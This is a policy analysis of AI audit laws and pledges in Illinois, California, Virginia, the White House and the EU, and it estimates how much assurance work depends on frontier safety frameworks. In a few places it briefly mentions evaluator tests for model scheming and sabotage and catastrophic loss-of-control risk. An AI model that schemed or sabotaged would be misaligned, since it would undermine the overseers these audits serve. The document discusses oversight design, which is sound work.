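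The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on company premises and can restrict note-taking. A named lead auditor signs the report, which must cover whether the developer substantially complied, where it materially deviated and why, how good its internal controls are, and what method the auditor used.

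Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them. Even the state's attorney general seems to have a right only to the redacted version. This is a weakness, because the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue without the evidence that the company considered most sensitive.

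The act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from the start of 2028 but sets no date for finishing the work, so the first public report may come well after that. A company that hired its auditor in December 2028 could publish its first report in the second half of 2029.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the act covers, which take in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity is therefore probably the stronger deterrent.

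### Who writes the auditor's criteria

Whether an audit law ties paid work to frontier safety frameworks depends mostly on who writes the criteria. If a law requires auditors to check a developer against its own framework, they can't do the work without that document. When a public body or a standards group sets the requirements instead, auditors can do the same work whatever the developer's policy contains.

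Suppose one developer promises in its framework that biologists will test whether every new model can help with weapons and that the chief scientist will approve the results before release. The company releases four models in a year and has no approval on file for one of them. Its auditor reports the deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. A rival promises only "appropriate testing" in its framework and has two engineers spend a weekend testing each of its four models. The rival's auditor has little to report, so the more careful company comes out worse.

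An outside standard would apply equally to both companies. It might require that a team of trained testers spend 200 hours trying to get help with weapons from a model, and that the model give them nothing beyond what is already public. Neither company could relax the test by editing its own policy, and the test would still apply if both companies abolished their frameworks.

Illinois's audits check developers against their own frameworks. The NYU Stern Center describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards" and regards this as crucial to the law. A company's promises mean more when somebody checks them, but fining a company for breaking its promises also gives it a reason to promise less. The act limits this by requiring the framework to address all ten subjects and the developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change, though nobody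 has to approve the change.

The law also helps to preserve the framework, since a large developer can't abolish a document that the state requires. It defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so developers have considerable room to redesign theirs. Anthropic's reorganised policy would probably qualify. Thresholds are one of the ten subjects, so a company that wanted to drop them would at least have to explain its approach. A redesign would change the auditor's checklist, but the yearly engagement would continue.

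One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This requirement could gradually move Illinois towards outside standards. If another body writes a good test of whether a model helps with weapons, developers could adopt it in their frameworks, and auditors would then apply it without any change to the Illinois law.

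### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern the bodies that do the checking, which are called independent verification organisations (IVOs) in several American measures. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (28 October 2026) reports that both became law in 2026. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or performing an AI audit. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified on the bills, so it has a reason to present them as important.

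The governor had until 30 September to act on the session's final bills. California laws without an urgency clause normally take effect the following 1 January, which would be 1 January 2027 for these two, although individual duties can start later.

Both laws regulate the supply of audits, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor, publish a result or repeat an audit every year, so demand has to come from elsewhere. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish frameworks. Adding an audit requirement would be a simple next step, but lawmakers haven't taken it.

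California belongs with the regimes that use outside standards, because the working groups, not the developers, will write them. But those standards may cover only verifiers' training, independence and record-keeping, and not how safe a model has to be. In that case, a registered auditor will still need criteria for the model itself and may use the developer's framework. The coalition reports that state lawmakers are using the NIST framework as a baseline. If California's working groups do the same, their standards will be familiar to firms that already serve ordinary companies.

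AB 1405 could affect those firms before it affects anyone who examines frontier models. If its definition of an AI audit is as broad as the coalition's summary suggests, a consultancy that checks a recruitment chatbot for a Californian employer will have to register. That would settle who may call themselves an auditor, which New York City's hiring law left open. But unless the state checks auditors' skills, the register will show customers who is in business without showing whether they are competent.

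Virginia has done less. HB 797, which would normally take effect on 1 July, directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study and recommend how a state agency might license IVOs. The coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 and thinks the technology industry around Washington could make the state a good place for IVO start-ups. A licence won't bring them customers unless somebody also requires or rewards the use of a licensed auditor, and HB 797 does neither. It is too early to put Virginia on either side, although a licensing agency would probably set some requirements of its own.

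### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
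- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

Accountants will find this structure familiar because large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. Either an auditor or an "evaluator" can fill the third layer, so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably use the evaluators already working inside them. Most of the new work from the accord may therefore be at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

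The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The order is odd because an auditor that starts on 31 December will have no minimum standards to audit against for another month. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The reported terms also don't require a repeat audit or a public report.

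Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls, and each company sets its own minimum standards for them. As in Illinois, the company therefore writes the criteria. But a company could keep all four of the accord's promises without publishing a safety framework, so the paid work under the accord doesn't depend on frontier frameworks. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which could eventually replace their internal ones.

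Duball describes the assessment requirements as broad and notes that the White House announced no way to enforce them (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Basu (2026) summarised the terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump doubted how much outsiders could do, telling reporters that it is very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models".

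Desai of Schellman calls the missing definitions of competence and independence a critical gap. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She adds that if an evaluator found a serious security flaw and the developer disputed it or tried to narrow the scope, only the contract would protect the evaluator under the accord. She proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, and independent review of the assessors' own work. Schellman would do well under all four measures, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it.

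Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave one answer at the signing when he said the accord "is a start" and not the only thing the companies will ever do. The text also leaves room for lawmakers to turn the measures into law later. A better reason not to define everything at once is that strict early qualifications could shut out small evaluators, as they could in a clearinghouse. But that reason doesn't apply to everything on Desai's list. The companies could agree now, without settling any scientific question, that an auditor must own no shares in its client and must publish its conflicts of interest. Illinois law already includes similar rules.

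### External evaluation under the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this category. The Act requires developers to evaluate such models but does not require them to use outside evaluators.

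The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, alongside their own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip the external tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few frontier evaluators are available, the second exception could easily become common.

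Evaluations accompany the risk assessment for a new or substantially changed model, so they follow no fixed schedule. The results go to the European Commission's AI Office in a confidential report. The public gets a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

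Unlike the Illinois audits, the code's external evaluations don't depend on frameworks, although much of the rest of the code does. Each signatory must write a safety and security framework, in which it sets limits of acceptable risk. The external evaluators measure what the model can do, and the company then compares the results with those limits. If a new kind of document replaced the framework, the company would have to reconsider its limits, but the evaluators could run the same tests.

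### A federal draft

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, includes a part on independent verification. It creates no demand for audits while it remains a draft, and Duball reported in September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed legislation. Lawmakers can also still change its wording. The bill would extend the Illinois approach to the whole country if verifiers only confirmed that developers follow their own frameworks, but it would be closer to California's approach if an agency or the verifiers set the requirements.

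A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must, among other things, require independent audits at least as demanding as the state's. The White House accord almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary and has no comparable rules on reporting incidents.

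### Could audits protect the companies more than the public?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than people. A company can show a clean report to regulators, journalists and juries even if the auditor looked at very little.

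The most direct protection an audit could give a developer would be legal. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved body a defence against some injury lawsuits. The Transparency Coalition's summary of the final law mentions no such defence. In Illinois, the audit gives the developer no immunity, and the act states that its duties don't relieve anyone of duties under other laws. A defendant could still cite a favourable audit report in court, but the other side could point to what the auditor left out.

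The warning about neglected harms applies strongly to the Illinois act. It defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a loss of control. The definition excludes a chatbot that harms thousands of teenagers one at a time, or one that marks down older job applicants. That scope is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but readers may think "passed its safety audit" covers much more than catastrophic risk.

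The coalition offers a more hopeful comparison with financial auditing, where a firm risks its reputation with every audit it signs. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But reputation works less well when failures are hard to see. Enron's missing money came to light within a few years, whereas an auditor that overlooked weak tests for biological weapons might go decades without an incident that exposed the mistake. Publishing the auditor's method, as Illinois requires, helps because other experts can find the weakness before anything goes wrong.

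Replacing company-written criteria with outside standards would still leave problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build, that it is hard to predict how people will use a model, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A state agency that wrote a detailed safety test today might choose the wrong one and then take years to change it. Company frameworks already exist, and auditors can already check whether companies keep the promises in them. The sensible course is to begin with framework audits and add outside minimums wherever a test has proved reliable, so that a company can't pass by promising very little.

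### How many developers are covered?

No official list of large developers exists yet. Illinois has to publish the names of those that file disclosure statements, so the first proper count should come in 2027. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly meet both conditions too. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few large Chinese companies might, depending on how much computing power they have used and whether they operate their models in the state. A fair estimate is five to ten companies in total.

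The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, but only signatories have agreed to follow the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That makes about seven signatories likely to have a model in the relevant category.

| Measure | What the auditor judges against | Does the work depend on the developer's framework? | Frequency and start | Developers obliged or pledged |
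|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The act and the developer's own framework | Yes | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | 5 to 10 (estimate) |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards still to come from state working groups | No | No audit duty | 0 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | Undecided | Study only | 0 |
| White House accord | The company's internal controls | No | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, no set frequency | 6 |
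| EU code of practice | Each systemic risk, by testing the model | Mostly no | By model, since August 2025 | About 7 (estimate) |
| Great American AI Act | Not settled | Undecided | Draft only | 0 |

The numbers can't be added up because they overlap heavily. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear under all three measures that cover any companies, and together the measures probably cover about a dozen different companies.

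With so few clients, the Illinois mandate won't create a large market by itself. If eight developers each needed six auditors for three months a year, at the $430,000 per person per year that METR's 2025 appeal implied, each audit would cost about $650,000 and all eight about $5 million. If every developer kept six auditors all year, as Anthropic does with METR's team, the total would be about $21 million. Commercial firms may charge much more than a nonprofit spends, but even five times that total would be about a fifth of what independent AI assurance seems to produce in the UK alone.

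## How much of the work is built on frontier safety frameworks

Work tied to frontier safety frameworks probably makes up only 1% to 9% of independent AI assurance in the US and Britain combined. About half of the higher figure would come from Illinois audits that don't begin until 2028.

### A test with three grades

An assessment is directly tied to frontier safety frameworks if its criteria come from one or from a law that requires one. It is indirectly tied if the assessor reuses tests made for such frameworks. It is untied if it is based on an enterprise framework, a security standard or a sector-specific law.

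Suppose a team of biologists tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon. If an auditor uses their results to check a promise in the developer's framework, the work is directly tied. If a company that sells AI agents to laboratories hires the same team to run the same tests on its product, the work is indirectly tied. A SOC 2 examination of how that company protects its customers' data is untied.

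| Seller | Directly tied | Indirectly tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | None announced | None announced | All announced services, such as SOC reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
| Specialist companies | None found | Perhaps tests of AIUC-1's two guardrails against cyberattacks and weapons | Bias audits, security tests, compliance software and the rest of AIUC-1 |
| Credentials | None, apart from possible exam questions on frontier laws | None | All the published exam topics |
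| Frontier evaluators | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Tests for dangerous abilities, scheming and sabotage | Incident investigations, interpretability, METR's study of research speed |

The Big Four's row could change soon. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the bill, said people broadly expected AI labs to be able to use the Big Four for the Illinois audits. He thought METR, Transluce and AVERI were also possible. Lawyers describe the scope of those audits differently. DLA Piper (2026) describes a check on the act's section about frontier frameworks, while Levi and colleagues describe a more general check on a developer's compliance. On either reading, the work is directly tied to frontier safety frameworks, because the act requires one.

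The evaluators are the hardest group to grade. The team that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published the first framework. Developers later built similar tests into their frameworks, so "indirectly tied" probably overstates the evaluators' connection to them. The incident investigations are not based on an enterprise framework either. They are in the last column because they would go ahead unchanged if every frontier framework disappeared.

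### A rough estimate of the frontier share

METR sought about $15 million for 2026. If it spends that much and Apollo and Transluce each spend half as much, the three together spend about $30 million a year. A high estimate of $100 million includes $40 million for METR, which is plausible given its recent fundraising, $15 million each for Apollo and Transluce, and $30 million for everyone else.

Illinois audits of eight developers would cost between about $5 million and about $105 million a year. The low figure is for three months' work on each developer at a nonprofit's rates, and the high figure is for year-round teams at five times those rates.

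The size of the market is harder to estimate, because no official figure covers the US. Independent assurance in the UK produces about £0.4 billion of gross value added, or $520 million at $1.30 to the pound. If American organisations buy assurance in proportion to the US economy, which is about eight times as large as Britain's, the two countries' markets total about $4.7 billion. The total falls to about $2.1 billion if the American market is only three times the size of the British one. The UK figure excludes nonprofits, so the work tied to frontier safety frameworks has to be added to the total before calculating its share.

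| | Low share | High share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' yearly spending | $30 million | $100 million |
| Illinois audits | $5 million | $105 million |
| Tied work | $35 million | $205 million |
| Other independent assurance, US and UK | $4.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Tied work as a share of the total | 0.7% | 9% |

Both shares overstate how much of the work is tied to frontier safety frameworks, because they count everything the evaluators do as tied, including work in the last column of the first table. The evaluators' budgets also include computing power bought from others, which GVA would exclude.

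Of the figures in the table, the price of the Illinois audits affects the share most. Raising it from $5 million to $105 million, with everything else as in the low estimate, lifts the share from 0.7% to 2.8%. Raising the evaluators' spending to $100 million instead gives 2.2%, and using the smaller market size instead gives 1.7%.

Anthropic's deal with Accenture could matter more than any of these. If all of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to evaluation, the low share would rise to 4.8% and the high share to 16%. The table excludes the deal because it is not known how much of the money will go to evaluation.

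None of the Illinois money has to be spent before 2028. Without it, the share of work tied to frontier safety frameworks is between 0.6% and 4.6% today, and nearly all of that is tied only indirectly, if at all. The exceptions are a few METR reviews that examine claims made under a developer's framework, and the developers don't pay METR for them. There is therefore almost no commercial market yet for directly tied work.

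Congress could increase the amount of work built on frontier safety frameworks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for state lawmakers, reports that the draft Great American AI Act would make large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework is adequate. Two engagements a year could cost nearly twice as much as one, though a second visit six months after the first would probably cost less.

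### Work inside the developers

Most people who work with frontier safety frameworks are probably employees of the companies that wrote them. They run the tests, build the safeguards and write the reports that outside evaluators later review. Nobody sells this work, so an estimate of independent assurance leaves it out. The UK government's £1.01 billion total includes developers' in-house work but doesn't separate frontier companies from other developers.

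No reliable public count of these employees exists. If each of six frontier developers has between 50 and 200 people who mainly carry out its framework, those people would cost between $130 million and $516 million a year at the $430,000 per person that METR's budget implied. Developers pay more than nonprofits, so the actual cost would be higher.

Including these employees brings the total for work tied to the frameworks to about $165 million to $720 million, roughly three-quarters of it inside the developers. Because this total includes in-house work, it should be compared with the whole market, including other companies' in-house work. Scaling up the £1.01 billion as before puts the tied work at between 1.4% and 12% of that market.

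The share rises only modestly because the market total also grows. More of the jobs that depend on the frameworks are inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind than in the assurance industry. Even these jobs depend on the frameworks less than they seem to, because a company that abandoned its framework would still want to know whether its next model could attack computer networks, if only to avoid being sued.

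### What a redesign would cost

If developers dropped their own capability thresholds and agreed to common tests set by an outside body, staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce would need time to learn the new rules and rewrite their procedures. Assuming this took each person four weeks and each organisation has a yearly budget of $15 million, the one-off cost to the three would total about $3.5 million. METR alone raised about 20 times that amount in six months.

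The evaluators would lose few contracts, because a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons measures the same ability whichever document requires it. METR might stop reviewing one company's risk reports in their present form. But an outside body that wanted common tests would need people to design them, and the existing evaluators would be obvious candidates.

An accounting firm that won an Illinois audit would have to rewrite its audit programme, the list of steps its staff follow. If that made the next audit take a third longer, it would add about $215,000 per developer on the lower estimate, or $1.7 million for all eight. The firm would keep the contract, because state law would still require the audit.

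The remaining sellers would barely be affected. AIUC might reword two of its 49 controls in one of its regular updates. IAPP might revise a few exam questions about frontier laws, and ISACA and PECB would have nothing to change. The Big Four's announced services would stay the same, though a team preparing to bid for frontier audits might have to redo some of its work.

The developers would pay the most. Four weeks of retraining for 300 to 1,200 employees would cost between $10 million and $40 million. But they also decide whether to redesign their frameworks, and Anthropic overhauled its policy in February 2026. Eight months later, METR's team there had more access than ever. This is a single case, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face increased demand for outside evaluation in the same period. Still, evaluators evidently don't have to lose work when a developer redesigns its framework.

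General auditors have an even stronger claim to flexibility, because they regularly take on new subjects. After Congress regulated stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, AICPA told regulators that its own criteria were suitable for the examinations the law required and that issuers were already using them for monthly reports. On emissions reporting, Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA comments on assurance standards for California climate law* describes a state proposal to accept two international assurance standards until December 2026 and a newer one after that. Accountants can plan for a change like this because the rest of the engagement stays much the same.

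The argument works for checks of records and controls. An accountant who can verify that an executive approved a test under the old framework can verify it under a new one. The argument works less well for judging the quality of the test, which the draft federal law would require. A general auditor would need scarce technical experts to do that under any design, and their time would cost far more than a new checklist.

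### What assessors asked for in Illinois and California

The public record of the Illinois and California bills shows very little lobbying by auditors for the present framework design, though one would expect them to lobby for it if they depended on it heavily. Audit firms mostly asked the state to recognise auditors, accountants promoted their own standards, and the frontier evaluators are largely absent. Developers and advocacy groups did much more to shape the rules.

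The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour. The Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then amended the bill to add rules on who may do an audit and what it must cover. Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency had requested or recommended changes in that round. CNHI names no audit firm or evaluator among them.

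So at least one future client helped to write the rules for its own auditor. That isn't necessarily improper, since the amendments made the audit stricter in some respects, but it is better evidence that developers influenced the rules than that assessors did. WIRED quotes an opponent of the bill, Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group, Chamber of Progress, has Google and Amazon among its partners. He said the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" in a regime that was "all liability and no standards". TechNet, another industry group, also objected to the lack of national standards, but neither group asked for a different kind of framework.

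California's AB 1405, which sets up the register of auditors, drew more support from audit firms. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the compliance auditor A-LIGN among its supporters, alongside Anthropic. Werner's *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (2025) reports that the specialist auditor BABL AI backed an earlier version. A register gives auditors official standing and may shut out some competitors, and it works with any framework design.

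The final law requires only some AI auditors to register. From 1 January 2029, it bars unregistered firms from selling audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A firm probably wouldn't have to register to certify the supermarket's chatbot supplier against ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard isn't state law. Registration could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered all of it, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which would be hard for a small bias auditor to afford.

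Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's independence rules by following their profession's code and attestation standards. Other registered auditors must follow the rules themselves, which include a 12-month wait before someone audits work they were responsible for at a former employer. The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, had previously opposed the bill. The exemption for accountants may explain why the board was not on the list of opponents verified on 25 August 2026, when the Senate made its last amendments.

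The companion bill, SB 813, shows a similar pattern. Its sponsor, Fathom, promotes independent verification organisations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of the original 2025 bill, said Fathom "hopes" to become one of the private bodies that would certify AI products. This is the clearest case of a would-be assessor asking for a scheme it could work in. But the scheme did not depend on developers having frontier safety frameworks, because each certifier would have proposed its own method. Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, supported the 2026 version.

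In July 2026 the Assembly committee proposed adding a practising accountant to the commission that would write safety standards. It also defined the minimum standard partly in terms of the "design and implementation of internal controls", which is familiar auditing language. The committee attributed these changes to unnamed stakeholders. In August lawmakers removed the commission and its power to write standards (Business Software Alliance, 2026). The bill still asked the state to align its procedures with professional audit and assurance standards where practicable.

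The scheme that remains in SB 813 is modest, and Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it voluntary. Under the version described in CalMatters' *SB 813*, the state has until January 2028 to set up a process for selecting and regulating verifiers.

No Big Four firm appears among the listed supporters or opponents of either California bill. The closest thing in the record to a Big Four view is a letter on SB 813 from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that includes EY and opposed both bills. In the letter, the alliance favoured enterprise frameworks, preferring international standards from ISO, the NIST framework, and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves. Membership doesn't commit a company to every position the alliance takes, though, since OpenAI is also a member but supported the Illinois audit.

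KPMG had a less direct influence. The committee analysis of AB 1405 cites a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies in which 91% of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. Lawmakers have reason to treat that finding with some caution, because KPMG sells audits. The survey supported audits in general and did not address thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

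The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has promoted its members in a similar way. In a submission to the federal government, it emphasised that accountants follow recognised standards and that outsiders review their quality systems every three years (AICPA, 2025). Judging by *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, some in the profession think governments have ignored them. The Assembly's proposed seat for an accountant suggests that lawmakers paid them at least a little attention.

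METR, Apollo and Transluce are also missing from the lists of supporters for both California bills. The lists therefore contain no public evidence that they asked for the present framework design or for a mandate, though they may have had influence by advising officials privately.

### Who would defend the present design

A small group can protect a policy if it has rare expertise and officials consult it. The evaluators have that expertise. METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks, and its staff work inside two leading developers. A government would have few other people to ask. The evaluators would therefore have more influence than their market share of about 1% suggests if a legislature considered replacing the frameworks.

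The evaluators have little financial reason to defend the current design of frontier safety frameworks, because donors pay for most of their work. They have also been arguing for changes. METR wants regular assessments of whole companies, and Apollo wants evaluators working inside companies long before a model is finished. Neither proposal depends on the capability thresholds in today's frameworks.

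In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that regulation require an independent evaluator to publish a review of each developer's latest risk report. Risk reports are a central part of the policy Anthropic adopted in February, so the proposal would make the company's current practice a legal duty for its rivals. The practice may be a good one, but if the law named risk reports specifically, replacing them later would take new legislation.

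State laws could do more than any auditor to preserve the present design. DLA Piper sees the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois as an emerging national standard. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that such modest rules might get "locked in as the long-term norm". Changing them would mean persuading three legislatures, and companies that had adapted to them might object.

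Auditors could add to that resistance after 2028. On the high estimate, each Illinois audit would bring in about $13 million a year, enough to make a firm care about the law. But that income would depend on the duty to hire an auditor, so the firm could accept a complete change of criteria as long as the state kept that duty.
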